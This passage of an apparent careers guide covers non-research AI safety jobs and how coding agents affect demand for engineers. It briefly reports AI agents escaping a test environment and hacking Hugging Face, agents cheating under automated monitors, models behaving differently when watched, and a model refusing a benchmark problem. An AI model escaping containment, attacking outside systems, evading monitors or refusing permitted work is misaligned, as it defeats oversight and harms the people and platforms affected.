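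Routine security work is probably the most exposed to automation. A model can read 10,000 alerts overnight, but a company will be slower to let it decide who can access the model weights or whether to stop a training run over a suspected break-in. Someone choosing between two ordinary security jobs should therefore prefer the one that involves designing systems or handling real incidents, even if sorting alerts pays a little more.

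## Research management, operations, policy and communications

A research manager helps researchers plan, finish and communicate their projects without directing the science. Most published accounts of the job come from MATS, which gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor.

### A research manager's week

*About my Job* describes the work of a research manager at MATS in London in 2025, who had an aerospace engineering degree and ten years' experience in technical product jobs in finance. The main weekly work was a half-hour meeting with each fellow, plus about an hour of follow-up per fellow.

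A fellow might spend three weeks testing whether a model behaves better when it believes somebody is watching, without getting useful results. A research manager might ask what result would persuade the fellow to give up, and suggest a smaller experiment that could finish by Friday. They would also work out what to ask the mentor, who has little time. Afterwards, the manager comments on the fellow's draft plan, finds out why the computing budget has run out, and sends the mentor a progress report that omits anything sensitive.

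Some fellows want only a short weekly check-in, while others want practice interviews or someone to talk to when the research is going badly. The London manager had to make a conscious effort to be critical, because too much support and too little criticism early in a project can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments.

Ten fellows at an hour and a half each would take up 15 hours a week. The London manager also set up a catering system, looked for office space, planned talks and drafted policies. After becoming senior, the manager also supervised other managers, and by then research management took less than half the week.

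MATS fellows have estimated that they get 18% more done because of their research managers. If so, a manager with six fellows adds 6 × 0.18 ≈ 1.1 fellows' worth of research without taking more of the mentors' time. But people are poor judges of how much they would have done without help.

### How much research a manager must have done

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, and argues that great ones don't have to be great researchers.

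MATS's requirements mostly support this. Its advert, *Research Manager* (2026), requires a bachelor's degree in a scientific or social subject or equivalent experience, and familiarity with the basic ideas of catastrophic AI risk. It also requires two to five years in some combination of project management, research management, people management, technical research, policy and mentoring. Somebody with four years of project management and no research would meet the experience requirement. A PhD is only "desirable". The pay is $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London, and senior managers can earn up to $200,000 or £150,000.

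The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that runs fellowships near Harvard, has stricter requirements. Its ideal candidate for *Research Manager, AI Safety*, which pays $100,000 to $145,000, has a bachelor's degree and research experience, and understands research "from the inside". That experience can come from policy analysis, consulting or industry as well as from a university. Strong applicants do a paid test, which may involve giving feedback on a research proposal.

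MATS's managers don't entirely agree on how much technical knowledge their job requires. The London manager found that deep technical understanding wasn't always necessary, though a manager does need to know where a project fits in the field. Some colleagues have written that being friendly and supportive isn't enough without a technical background, and that research managers often have advanced degrees.

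The claim is sound if it means that a mediocre researcher can be an excellent manager, but it is much less plausible for someone who has never done research. For example, a fellow might report that a new kind of training cut a model's rate of lying from 12% to 7%, without having trained a second model on the same amount of ordinary text for comparison. A manager who has never run an experiment may not notice that any extra training might have had the same effect. A manager who has run a few unremarkable experiments probably would, perhaps from having made the same mistake. A year or two of ordinary research is probably enough to learn to spot such problems.

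Temperament may rule out more people from research management than lack of research skill does. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative warns applicants that it will judge them by what the fellows they manage achieve, and that the job won't satisfy anyone who mainly wants to build their own publication record. Managers do sometimes become co-authors, however.

### Operations and fieldbuilding

Operations staff keep an organisation running. If a nonprofit with 12 employees wants to double in size, for example, operations staff may have to work out whether its grants will cover the new salaries, draft contracts for people in two countries, run the hiring rounds, and find a venue for a workshop. In a small organisation, one person may do all of this. Larger ones hire specialists in finance, recruitment or events.

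A chief of staff works for one leader and takes on whatever that leader has no time for, such as preparing a budget decision or finding out why a team keeps missing its deadlines. In the survey of 38 leaders, this was one of the hardest jobs to fill. Barnes thinks "organisation-building skills" best describes what it takes. Several of the leaders recommended startups as a place to learn operations.

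Fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a field grows. Fieldbuilders run fellowships, support university groups, give career advice, and advise donors on which organisations to fund.

Employers often divide operations into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations include finance and law, where an experienced professional can usually start without knowing anything about AI safety. Soft operations include managing programmes and developing talent, where knowledge of the field matters more. For example, someone choosing between two mentors for a fellowship should know which of their research areas is already overcrowded.

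The division is rough, though. GovAI's *Hiring Associate* is a recruitment post, but GovAI lists familiarity with AI safety as only "nice to have" and doesn't ask for a degree. It mainly wants someone unusually careful with repetitive work, because the job involves moving thousands of applicants through each round without losing any. The salary is £74,000 to £85,000 in London or $120,000 to $136,000 in Washington.

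Requirements for chief of staff jobs vary even within one employer. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, did not require technical experience for the chief of staff of its technical safety team. Another of its teams, which was preparing for AGI to arrive soon, wanted a chief of staff who knew much more about how AI might develop.

| Post | Knowledge of AI safety | Where suitable people come from |
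|---|---|---|
| Finance or legal specialist | Often none | Any sector |
| Hiring associate at GovAI | Helpful but not required | Administration, recruiting, customer service |
| Research manager at MATS | Basic ideas | Research, policy, project management, coaching |
| Chief of staff | Depends on the team | Startups and other growing organisations |
| Fieldbuilder | Deep, including who works on what | Mostly AI safety itself |

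In small organisations, nearly every operations post requires some familiarity with the field.

### Why posts stay empty despite hundreds of applicants

People in AI safety call workers in these jobs "generalists", even when they specialise in something other than research. In April 2026, Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, published *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. Many organisations had told them that a non-research opening draws hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements of strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. Research openings attracted dozens of qualified applicants.

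Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 20% are committed enough, 15% know the field well enough and 10% are good enough at the work. If these qualities are unrelated, the expected number with all three is

400 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.2.

In reality, committed people are more likely to know the field, so the number would be somewhat higher. If the employer were willing to teach the new hire about AI safety, the expected number would rise to 400 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 8. Much of the dispute over the shortage therefore depends on how long that teaching takes.

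Kairos and Constellation blame a lack of training. They counted about 300 places a year on fellowships for non-researchers, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for researchers, and estimated that the few fieldbuilding programmes led to only five to ten hires a year. They started the Generator Residency to help, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes its first group. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, senior posts are also hard to fill because most candidates are either committed but junior, or experienced but don't share the mission.

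The opposing view is that employers search too narrowly. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked qualified to advance, yet interviewees also said some posts stayed empty for months. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a work trial, for a job managing a small team.

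Five people involved in hiring described screening applicants' values using signs such as the events they had attended and the vocabulary they used. People mostly attend these events and learn this vocabulary once they belong to the community, so these signs are a poor test of whether an outsider cares about AI risk.

The same project's earlier interviews, published as *AI safety is maturing*, included a senior professional with no AI safety experience who had learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. In a reply to a comment on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, its author explained that people with fieldbuilding experience exist outside AI safety, but employers have no obvious place to look for them. Another reader objected that tens of thousands of people do such work for environmental, labour, religious and other movements, and that many of their networks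 are on LinkedIn. If so, employers should look harder before concluding that fieldbuilders are scarce.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. Kairos and Constellation were announcing a training programme for generalists, and the two people behind the interviews were generalists trying to enter the field. Work trials are better evidence, but they don't support either side. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background excelled.

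There is probably a real shortage of people who can run a large part of an organisation with little guidance. For junior posts, employers probably ask for more knowledge of AI safety than the work requires. Applicants with ordinary administrative experience can expect fierce competition, despite reports of a shortage.

### A web designer's first six months

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes trying to enter the field from late 2025. For about six months she treated her paid work as a side project. She redesigned the events page of AISafety.com and rebuilt another organisation's website without pay. She also took two career advice calls, attended a conference in London, completed a short BlueDot course and applied for a longer one. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract. She had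 offered her services directly to organisations, and does not say how many jobs, if any, she applied for.

Advisers had repeatedly told her to write in public. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts about this advice and replied that applicants should clearly demonstrate success in the work they want to be hired for. By that standard, two finished websites are better evidence than a dozen essays. Another reader argued that if demand for generalists were huge, nobody would have to do months of unpaid work to get a job, and that people should at least say "highly skilled generalists".

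Other outsiders have also been hired. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* is by a late-career changer who became MATS's operations director in June 2025, and whose path to the job began with conversations rather than a job board. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, hired its people and operations manager from outside the AI safety community, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Her earlier jobs included consulting and Singapore's civil service. These examples show that outsiders can get such jobs, but not how often they do.

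### Policy

Policy staff turn research into something that a government or company can act on, such as a memo, an amendment or an internal rule. Suppose a bill would make AI companies report "serious incidents" within 15 days. A policy adviser might have to write a definition that covers an AI agent breaking out of its test environment but not every software bug. They would then have to find the legislator's assistant who can change the text, and perhaps accept a 30-day deadline if the bill would otherwise fail.

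The leaders Barnes surveyed had trouble finding people with policy experience, but thought one to three years of it was plenty. That experience could include legal work, contributing to public consultations, or getting to know legislation and the people who write it.

Degrees matter more in government than in the other jobs this section covers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some government posts require a degree in law or policy, and others require citizenship or a security clearance. Many policy jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels. There is little public information about what policy employers want, but some unpublished data suggest that they particularly need experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

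Junior support posts let people see policy work up close. In August 2026 Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, advertised for an assistant to support the daily operations of its AI research programme (McBrien, 2026, *Program Assistant, Artificial Intelligence*). AI Now Institute's *AI Now is hiring a Program Associate* (2026) describes a similar post helping to produce the institute's main reports and events. People in these jobs make sure others' work comes out on time and without mistakes, and they get to know the experts and officials involved.

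### Communications

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* (2026) reported the following month that OpenAI had advertised several jobs explaining its safety efforts to the public. One involved helping with safety publications, threat reports and workshops, deciding which details matter, and helping outsiders understand "the uncertainties that remain".

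Describing research results accurately is the difficult part of a communications officer's job. Suppose engineers report that a new filter blocks 99% of known attacks. The officer has to ask how many attacks they tried and whether new ones would get through, then write a sentence that a journalist can't misread. This requires understanding the engineers' answers, but not being able to build the filter.

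Some jobs with similar titles are closer to marketing than to telling the public what went wrong in a test. Anthropic, for example, advertised for someone to communicate the "transformative potential of safe AI" to business customers.

Funders and nonprofits need writers too. In *Comms Officer (AI)*, the funder Coefficient Giving looked for someone with strong judgement and excellent writing to help its AI teams explain technical and policy work to different audiences. For someone without a relevant degree, the best evidence of these skills is probably a few clear articles on difficult subjects, so the advice to write in public makes much more sense for communications applicants than for web designers.

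### Grantmaking

Grantmakers decide which people and projects a funder should support. Suppose a researcher asks for $400,000 to start a group that tests AI agents. The grantmaker reads the plan, asks other researchers about the applicant's past work, checks whether the budget covers enough computing, and writes a recommendation. If a project seems badly needed but nobody has proposed it, the grantmaker may look for someone to start it.

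Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide made grants in AI safety, and that together they distributed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion in 2026 to work on catastrophic risks, including biological ones, and said its biggest constraint was people rather than money. Its grantmakers in that area are responsible for an average of more than $10 million each per year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which was written to recruit grantmakers, predicts that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move over $30 million in the first year.

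Coefficient Giving extended that round's deadline to 24 May 2026 because too few people had applied. Hazell said in a discussion titled *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* that many bright people who want to do good lack several of the traits a grantmaker needs. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says performance depends on the ability to judge people and projects, so experience as an investor, manager or recruiter helps. It also warns that people who like to stay with a problem until they have solved it won't enjoy the work.

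People disagree about how much experience grantmakers need. 80,000 Hours has suggested first becoming an excellent generalist in a field, which takes years, but Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school. For the junior grade on its technical team, Coefficient Giving looks for roughly six months to two years of relevant experience, which can include a research master's or a mentorship programme. For a role funding strategic communications, it required no grantmaking experience and expected many strong candidates to come from advocacy or campaigns.

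Critics object that AI policy grantmakers have done little advocacy themselves. One grantmaker replied that even advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked, so doing the work teaches them less than one might expect. This reply is partly convincing, but someone who has spent two years in a legislature has at least seen which proposals go unread.

Pay is high by nonprofit standards. The OpenAI Foundation offers $220,000 to $300,000 for its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* role. Grantmaking experience and a research record are both helpful but not required.

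### Auditing and compliance

Auditing may become a new source of jobs. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments come from a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explains that the internal team checks whether a company's safety controls work, the external auditor assesses them independently, and both send reports to a board committee.

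Suppose a company says it reviews every session in which an AI agent can reach the internet. An auditor could pick 60 sessions at random and look for a record of each review, which takes care and some statistics. If the company had skipped 5% of its reviews, the chance of finding all 60 records would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Finding all 60 is therefore good evidence that the company skipped fewer than 5%, but with a million sessions that could still mean almost 50,000 without a review. The auditor would also want to plant some fake break-ins to see whether the reviewers notice them, and making these realistic takes technical skill.

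So far, most of the visible work has gone to specialist evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) puts Apollo's team at only six people for four months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is giving a METR team access like an employee's, and also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

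AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing the most capable AI systems, provides the clearest evidence of new posts for people with other backgrounds. It has 14 employees, according to Built In's *AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)*, and has advertised for an auditing researcher. Its open call, *Expression of Interest*, covers policy, auditing, standards and programme management as well as engineering. Applicants describe an achievement that influenced a company, a public policy or their field, which counts for more than formal credentials.

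There is little evidence yet of AI safety auditing jobs at the large accounting firms. The Irish Times reported in *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC posted more adverts for AI specialists than for auditors in 2025. But most of the jobs that required experience of both involved building AI tools to help with ordinary audits.

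It is also unclear who will pay for independent auditing. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that funding, access and reporting are all unsettled. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may face conflicts of interest. The accord also doesn't require anyone to create jobs. A company could staff its internal team with existing employees, as Anthropic did when it needed more people for its cybersecurity safeguards.

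Ordinary businesses are hiring for related compliance work, which involves checking how they use AI rather than testing the most capable models. The Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) is a recruiter's account of searching in India for consultants to assess a technology company's uses of AI against its own policies. The recruiter found only a handful of people already doing exactly that work, so the shortlist came mainly from privacy and risk management, and the client trained the consultants thoroughly before they handled live cases. A privacy lawyer could move into this work fairly easily, but would need much more technical knowledge to join a team that tests unreleased models.

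## How coding agents change the demand for engineers and assistants

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. They probably affect research engineers and assistants more than managers, policy staff or grantmakers, because code is unusually easy to check automatically.

### How much of the work AI now does

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The share was over 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 25% in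 October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it.

Such percentages are hard to compare. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* notes that some companies count new code and others count shipped code. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a "contribution" or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes.

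Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's overall share of its research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but didn't run any measured area alone. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The 26% is therefore a rough estimate, and it covers all of the company's AI research, not just safety.

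Engineers at Anthropic contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though their productivity rose by less than that. The typical engineer's figure for the second quarter was eight times, which Anthropic said almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey, 130 of its research staff estimated how much more they produced with the newest model than they would with no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

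An example shows why the gain is much smaller than the amount of code suggests. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours on an evaluation, with 28 spent writing and debugging code and 12 spent agreeing definitions with the lead, reading transcripts and writing up the result. If agents cut the 28 hours to one, the evaluation still takes 13 hours. Coding is 28 times faster, but the engineer finishes only about three times as many evaluations. The 12 hours of other work rise from 30% of the job to over 90%.

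### Which tasks still need a person

Agents write and debug code very well. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though the judge was another copy of Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two to three days.

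The code also seems to last. Researchers found no significant difference in how often Anthropic's staff later deleted or reversed code by Claude and code by people, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The evidence on how well Claude reviews code is less clear. An automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs.

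Running experiments towards a fixed goal needs even less human help. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make this code four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. In *GPT-5.5*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who described researchers giving the model a rough idea in the evening and finding a finished set of experiments in the morning.

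Agents can now also design a series of experiments. Anthropic gave a group of them an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen both the problem and how to score it.

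Agents are weaker at deciding whether a result is real. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models and human experts on the same research problems. The best humans began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. An engineer supervising such an agent should therefore ask for repeated runs before believing an improvement.

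There is less evidence on assistants' work. Agents can reproduce published results almost every time when they have the original code and data, so a replication no longer takes up much of an assistant's month. They can also draft questionnaires, summarise papers and clean data. In the study of flattering chatbots, an agent could probably prepare the data in an hour, but somebody would still have to notice that deleting unfinished conversations would spoil the comparison.

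Interviews are less likely to be automated. An official may tell a think tank's assistant which reporting rules everyone ignores, but is unlikely to tell a chatbot. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Anthropic's own workforce study includes interviews and sales calls among the work that humans continue to do.

### Experienced engineers and juniors

The employers who spoke to MATS Research in late 2025 said senior engineers got far more out of agents than juniors did. Seniors noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to change. Juniors tended to accept any code that worked, and their teams later had to rewrite it.

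Suppose an agent building twelve tests writes a separate file-comparison program for each. All twelve work, so a junior engineer accepts them. A senior engineer asks for one shared program, because otherwise fixing a bug in one would leave it in the other eleven.

These employers expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years and to put more weight on judgement, dealing with people and directing AI systems. Teichman added in a comment that AI companies still want iterators, people who experiment quickly, but admit that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years. The companies are beginning to look for iterators with "extreme research taste", or people who can also come up with new research directions.

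These are employers' impressions, and nobody measured how seniors and juniors performed with the same agent. Most of the interviewees were also senior themselves, which may have biased them towards valuing seniority. The models have also changed since MATS did the interviews. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by June 2026. Juniors who accept an agent's code uncritically probably do less damage now, although they still won't catch an experiment that measures the wrong thing.

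### Is research taste the safe skill?

Common advice is to develop research taste, because agents will soon do everything else. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this claim with a benchmark. They define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but the benchmark covers only the last two.

The test consists of eight new problems in AI development, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The problems were kept secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip) and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours of the chip's time.

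The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They had the same coding agent and the same budget, but no AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt and compared how much chip time that person and the model needed to reach the same score. If the human took 40 hours and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient.

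Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A model's results often varied by orders of magnitude from one problem to another, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems.

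TasteVal's main omission is that it doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Its problems also came with a quick, reliable score, which safety research often lacks. For example, there is no ready-made score for whether an agent is "careful". When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried this harder version. The experiments were also tiny by the standards of AI companies, which run many at once on thousands of chips.

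None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new method, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. The comparison is therefore not evidence that people still have an advantage in invention.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing the choice of problems. Models have to predict which of two proposals for safety research experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. But TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the experiments to see which proposal was better. The researchers also agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance, until they had discussed their scores and dropped the ones they were unsure of.

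So the advice is half right. People still seem better at choosing questions, but engineers mostly use research taste to design the next experiment on somebody else's question, and the best model already does this more efficiently than experts when the results can be clearly scored. Newcomers will also find it hard to convince employers that they have taste if experienced researchers can barely agree on what it looks like. Anthropic suggests that taste may turn out to be "just another AI capability", one that models lack for a while and then acquire.

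### The case for fewer junior posts

Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own records, found that the decline coincided with a rapid rise in the hours worked by agents, which were six times employees' hours by August. In the company's April survey of its managers, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in an interview that the company now wants more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

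But the number of juniors can rise even as their share falls. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, while technical staff went from about 61% of employees to 56% and juniors from 21% of technical staff to 14%. The number of junior technical staff therefore rose from roughly 940 × 0.61 × 0.21 ≈ 120 to 5,300 × 0.56 × 0.14 ≈ 415. This is only a rough estimate because the dates don't match exactly. The growth is little comfort to someone applying now, because adverts for juniors have fallen especially sharply since December 2025.

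Broader US data suggest a similar trend for young people in software. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones, mainly because employers hired fewer young workers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, names software developers among the young workers most affected.

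Economists disagree about the cause. *Looking for the Ladder*, a reply by the Washington think tank EIG to the 2025 version of the study, attributes the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates. That explanation has weakened because the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, well after rates peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI is responsible, and the gap shrinks when they account for education.

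Two Anthropic economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, and only tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25, according to TechInformed. Hiring could slow without raising unemployment, because a graduate who can't get a software job may take another kind of job and never count as unemployed.

Safety employers are a tiny part of this labour market, so the national figures are weak evidence about their hiring. The figures matter more for the usual route into the field, because applicants often hear that they should first spend a few years in an ordinary software job, and young people seem to be finding those jobs harder to get.

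### The case for more posts, or different ones

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, argues that AI has led the company to hire a lot more people because each of them gets more done. This is plausible in safety research wherever a team has a long list of experiments it wants to run. If an engineer using agents can finish three evaluations instead of one, a funder gets more for each salary and may pay for another engineer.

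However, the extra money could go on computing instead. Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026. A nonprofit with $300,000 to spend might likewise prefer one engineer with a generous computing budget to two engineers without one.

Adding more agents also doesn't solve the shortage of senior researchers' time, and may make it worse. In Anthropic's interactive Claude sessions, the agent is waiting for a person about 80% of the time. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A senior researcher with an hour to spare can spend it on a junior colleague or on six agents. Juniors therefore compete with agents for supervision as well as for tasks, unless they can take over some of the supervising.

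A third prediction is that engineers and assistants will supervise agents. Staff at Anthropic now use 22% of their Claude sessions to manage and monitor other agents, up from 10% in autumn 2025. Reading everything that an engineer's or researcher's agents write would take an estimated 424 hours a week, more than twice the 168 hours in a week. Somebody has to decide what to read, build tools that find the worrying parts, and explain the results to colleagues. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

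Supervision may not create many jobs, though, because AI also does most of it. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a second automated check, and only about 50 cases reach a person. Building the monitor and testing what it misses takes much more work than reading those cases, but it requires an engineer who understands both the agents and the ways they can cheat.

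Companies can also give the new work to people they already employ. One Anthropic team wrote short texts for the company's website until AI took over that work in spring 2026, and then moved on to writing prompts and evaluations for Claude. This suggests that people without an engineering background can learn to write evaluations, but none of those jobs went to anyone outside the company.

### Skills that keep their value

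Which skills are worth learning depends partly on which prediction comes true. The table gives rough judgements for someone starting out now.

| Skill | Fewer junior posts | More posts per team | More supervision of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to a clear specification | Very little value | Some value, mostly for small fixes | Little value |
| Recognising badly designed software | High, but takes years to learn | High | High |
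| Designing experiments with a clear score | Falling | Useful while teams have computing to spare | Falling |
| Checking whether a result is real | High | High | Very high |
| Choosing research questions | High for the few who can prove it | High | Moderate |
| Security | High, mostly for experienced people | High | Very high |
| Interviewing and coordinating people | Moderate | Moderate | High |

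Checking results seems to be the best skill for a newcomer to learn. It is valuable under all three predictions, and a careful person can start learning it on a small project by rerunning an agent's experiment, reading the transcripts and looking for a more ordinary explanation of the result. Models will probably get better at this too, since they are capable of repeating a run.

Learning to program without an agent is still worthwhile, even if no employer wants the code. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried that relying on AI would make them lose the technical depth they needed to supervise it. Beginners have yet to develop that depth, and those who have never debugged code themselves will find it hard to tell when an agent has hidden a bug.

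## Testing whether these jobs suit you better than a doctorate

The first thing to settle is whether a person wants to spend most days choosing research questions, building things, or helping other people finish their work. What they already do without being asked is better evidence than what they imagine enjoying. When an experiment gives a strange result, one person might stay late to work out what it could mean, another might rewrite the software so that it can't happen again, and a third might notice that a colleague has been stuck on the problem for days and go to help.

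Only the first of them has an obvious reason to consider a doctorate. Rogers-Smith's guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, advises against a PhD for anyone who would rather do engineering than research. People who like helping others finish their work can usually rule out a doctorate too, since a research manager needs some research experience but not a research degree.

### Cheap tests first

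Many people don't know which kind of work they prefer, and trying each for a weekend will teach them more than another month of thinking. To try choosing questions, they can read a short safety paper, stop before its suggestions for future work, write down five follow-up experiments, and ask someone in the field which is worth running. To try building, they can write ten test cases and a scorer for a small evaluation. To try helping, they can spend an hour with a friend whose project has stalled and see whether it progresses in the following week.

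Anyone who still likes the work can spend a few weeks on it, and then apply for a fellowship or a research assistant post that lasts several months. A doctorate should come last because it takes the longest.

*AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) recommends doing concrete projects with fast feedback rather than reading, and watching how quickly you make progress. According to Ngo, another sign of fit is wondering why everybody else does something so badly. People seldom feel excellent at anything because their own ability seems normal to them. A few top researchers who read Ngo's draft said they had never had this experience, so not having it is little evidence of a poor fit.

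Someone torn between research and engineering should probably try research first. Rogers-Smith points out that research experience looks good on an application for an engineering job, but engineering experience helps much less with a doctoral application, which depends on publications and references.

### Three published tests

In 2022, DeepMind's safety teams said they would probably want to interview anyone who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. 80,000 Hours still cites this test. The candidate writes the software from the published description and tries to get roughly the same results. This tests programming, patience and the ability to find one's own mistakes, but not whether the candidate could have thought of the experiment.

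The Anthropic test, from Jones's *AI safety needs great engineers* (November 2021), is whether a person could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in it. 80,000 Hours makes this slightly harder by specifying a "complex" feature. Jones liked the test because Anthropic's engineers did something very similar all day. It measures whether someone can find their way around a huge codebase that strangers wrote. One reader objected that it also requires knowing a library well enough to see what it lacks, and suggested that safety groups publish a hard practice problem instead.

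The second half of Jones's test, which 80,000 Hours and Rogers-Smith both leave out, was a question about people's thoughts on AI and the future. Jones wanted a nuanced, well-considered answer, so a programmer who had never thought about the subject would have failed.

People who fail the first half may still become strong candidates. Rogers-Smith explains that it identified people whom Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week. It was not meant to show who could reach that level later. Jones thought an engineer who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time work.

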